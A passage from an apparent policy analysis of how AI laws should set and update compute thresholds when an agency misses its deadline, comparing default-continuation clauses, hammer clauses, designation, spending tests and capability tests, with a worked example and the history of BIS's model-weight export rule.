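The design makes sense for exports. Keeping a closed model out of a foreign country achieves little if anyone there can download a better one, much as limits on ordinary computers stopped making sense in the 1990s. The reasoning is weaker for a safety law, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when others can download a similar one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the ordinary use of open models carries significant and foreseeable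 risks. The White House nevertheless seems to have exempted these models from its own reviews. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary federal framework for reviewing AI models excludes open-weight ones, and that the administration does not plan to publish the framework.

A single developer, possibly in another country, can also raise a floating threshold for everyone with one release. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raised the possibility that the rule would encourage developers to release their models openly as an "escape hatch". *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says the exemptions made the control largely symbolic.

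Measurement is also difficult, because outsiders often have to estimate how much computing the best open model used. Companies could classify their own models with the help of BIS guidance and technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. The threshold also could only rise, so it did not account for developers who reached the same ability with less computing.

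Nobody knows how the design would have worked in practice, because BIS stopped enforcement two days before companies had to comply. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Setting the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run, as the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre suggested, would avoid rewarding open releases. It would still depend on companies disclosing their largest runs, and a model would fall outside the law as soon as a rival trained a much larger one.

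### Other ways to limit the damage

The simplest alternative is to let the old number expire. Covered companies would gain from the resulting gap and so have an incentive to prolong the rulemaking, even if the threat of a gap also pushed the agency to move faster. Expiry is useful only if a stricter rule then takes effect, as in Lipton's proposal for credit-card late fees. SB 1047 had no comparable fallback for its compute threshold.

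The best way to cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power is to designate it individually, as the EU's AI Act allows. The regulator can then reach one developer without changing the threshold for everyone. A legislature can assign threshold updates and designations to different bodies so that one overworked agency does not neglect both.

A second test beside compute can narrow or widen a law, depending on whether the drafter joins the tests with "and" or "or". If the second test is a cost test joined with "and", as in SB 1047, falling prices remove models from the law. Joining the tests with "or" adds models that the compute figure misses. For example, a law could cover any model above 10^26 operations or from a company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. A spending test is harder to escape through better training methods, but it does not cover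 a small company that builds something dangerous on a low budget.

A legislature could also let an outside body change the number. A scientific panel might act faster than an agency that has to answer thousands of comments, and a state could adopt a federal threshold automatically. But outside bodies miss deadlines too, as the European standards bodies did twice with their AI standards. They also answer less directly to voters, and companies can challenge a private group's power to decide whom a law covers. An outside body is easier to justify if it only proposes a number, which takes effect unless the legislature objects within a few months.

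### A worked example

Suppose a state law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It orders an agency to set a new number by 1 January 2027, and the agency has still not done so in January 2029. Three models are then on the market:

- Model A is new and used 10^29 operations, near the size of the largest run if growth continues at 4.6-fold a year.
- Model B used 2 × 10^26 operations at the start of 2027.
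- Model C is new and used 2 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency has tripled each year, that equals 1.8 × 10^26 operations at the start of 2027, so C is about as capable as B.

| Design | Line in January 2029 | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Default-continuation clause | 10^26 | A and B |
| Hammer clause with a lower number | 10^25 | A, B and C |
| Expiry on 1 January 2027 | None | None |
| Line follows the best open-weight model, assumed to have used 10^27 | 10^27 | A, if its weights are private |
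| One-tenth of the largest training run | About 1.7 × 10^28 | A |
| Old number plus designation | 10^26 | A and B, and C if the regulator names it |
| Old number and a cost above $100 million | 10^26 and $100 million | A, and B if its computing cost more than 50 cents per 10^18 operations |
| Old number, or a developer with over $100 million a year in frontier research | 10^26, or the spending test | A and B, and C if its developer spends that much |
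| Outside body sets the number | Its number, or 10^26 if it is also late | Depends on the number |
| Deadline suit filed in early 2027, at the usual pace | 10^26 until 2030 or 2031 | A and B |

A statute that set the threshold at 10^26 with no end date and no default-continuation clause would produce the same result as the first row. The hammer would roughly double the number of covered models under GovAI's median forecast.

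The default-continuation clause treats models B and C differently although they are about equally capable. The hammer covers both, and a threshold that moves with the frontier covers neither. The choice between the hammer and the moving threshold therefore depends on whether a model that capable is still dangerous in 2029.

### Which mistakes cost more?

A threshold can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and which error is worse depends on the duties it triggers. Suppose the law requires developers only to publish safety plans and report incidents, at a cost of $1 million per model. If an old threshold covers 50 harmless models, developers waste $50 million. If the same duties would have reduced the chance of a dangerous model causing a $100 billion disaster by one in 2,000, missing that model has the same expected cost.

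These figures are invented, and people disagree about how much a published plan reduces the danger. Still, the figures show why a threshold that is somewhat too low is acceptable in a transparency law. Developers above the threshold can also comply at a known cost, while the people who might be harmed by a model it fails to cover have no say in the matter.

The balance changes when the duties are heavy. SB 27 would restrict how much computing the largest developers can devote to frontier research, so covering the wrong company could stop useful work. A threshold that is too low also takes up regulators' attention, which matters if they have to examine each model closely.

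For a transparency law, the greater danger in keeping an old number is that models like C are not covered. This matters most if C's developer has no larger model and therefore no safety plan. Designation or a spending test would help more than raising the number, even though a higher number would better match the frontier. For a law that limits research, the old number needs faster correction, both up and down, so a clause that keeps it indefinitely is a poor fit.

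### Thresholds based on tests

A developer can still count operations and compare the total with a compute threshold of 10^26, however old that figure is. The result is clear, though it may be a poorer indicator of danger than it once was. An old threshold based on a test may not give even a clear result.

By January 2029, a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would probably cover almost every new general-purpose model. A clause that kept the 50% figure would then no longer pick out the most advanced models, as the threshold was meant to do. The organization that runs the test might also have retired it, or the test questions might have appeared in training data.

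A threshold based on a specific dangerous skill can last longer. If the threshold is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, that ability is no less dangerous when 50 models have it than when one does, so the law should cover all 50. The legislature can keep such a threshold in force if it also says who may replace an outdated test, and how quickly, without changing the skill being tested.

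A compute figure is the better fallback for general ability. The law could cover models that pass a test named by the agency, and apply a compute threshold whenever the agency has not confirmed a test within the past year. The AI Act's compute presumption already does something similar by keeping a capability-based definition usable when the Commission has not chosen a better measure.

### Who certifies that the agency is late?

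Under a default-continuation clause, the old number applies until a new one takes effect, so there is little need for anyone to certify a missed deadline. This is an advantage over a hammer clause, which changes people's duties when the deadline passes and so gives a late agency a reason to deny that it is late. The Department of Energy, for example, denied for more than two years that anything had triggered the light-bulb standard.

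The Diffusion Rule provides a test of outside review. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a "rule" that the department had to submit to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun withdrawing the rule and was using its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the withdrawal was unfinished, but found that the refusal to enforce was a final decision that Commerce should have submitted. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

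GAO decided in just under six months, much faster than a typical deadline suit, but it could not make Commerce enforce anything. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore expected the decision to have limited practical effect. Commerce formally withdrew most of the rule six months later. In the meantime, Pillsbury, a law firm, advised companies to keep checking their exports against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute and might change its policy.

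The 10^26 threshold for model weights was law for 18 months, but nobody enforced it. A default-continuation clause can also leave an AI threshold in effect but unenforced. The legislature can reduce this risk by letting someone other than the agency that missed its deadline, such as a state attorney general, enforce the duties.

If the statute uses a hammer, or a second fallback once the agency is a year late, an auditor could publish a notice within a few days of the missed date to prevent confusion. The notice should record the change but not be required for it to take effect, so that a slow or reluctant auditor cannot delay the new threshold.
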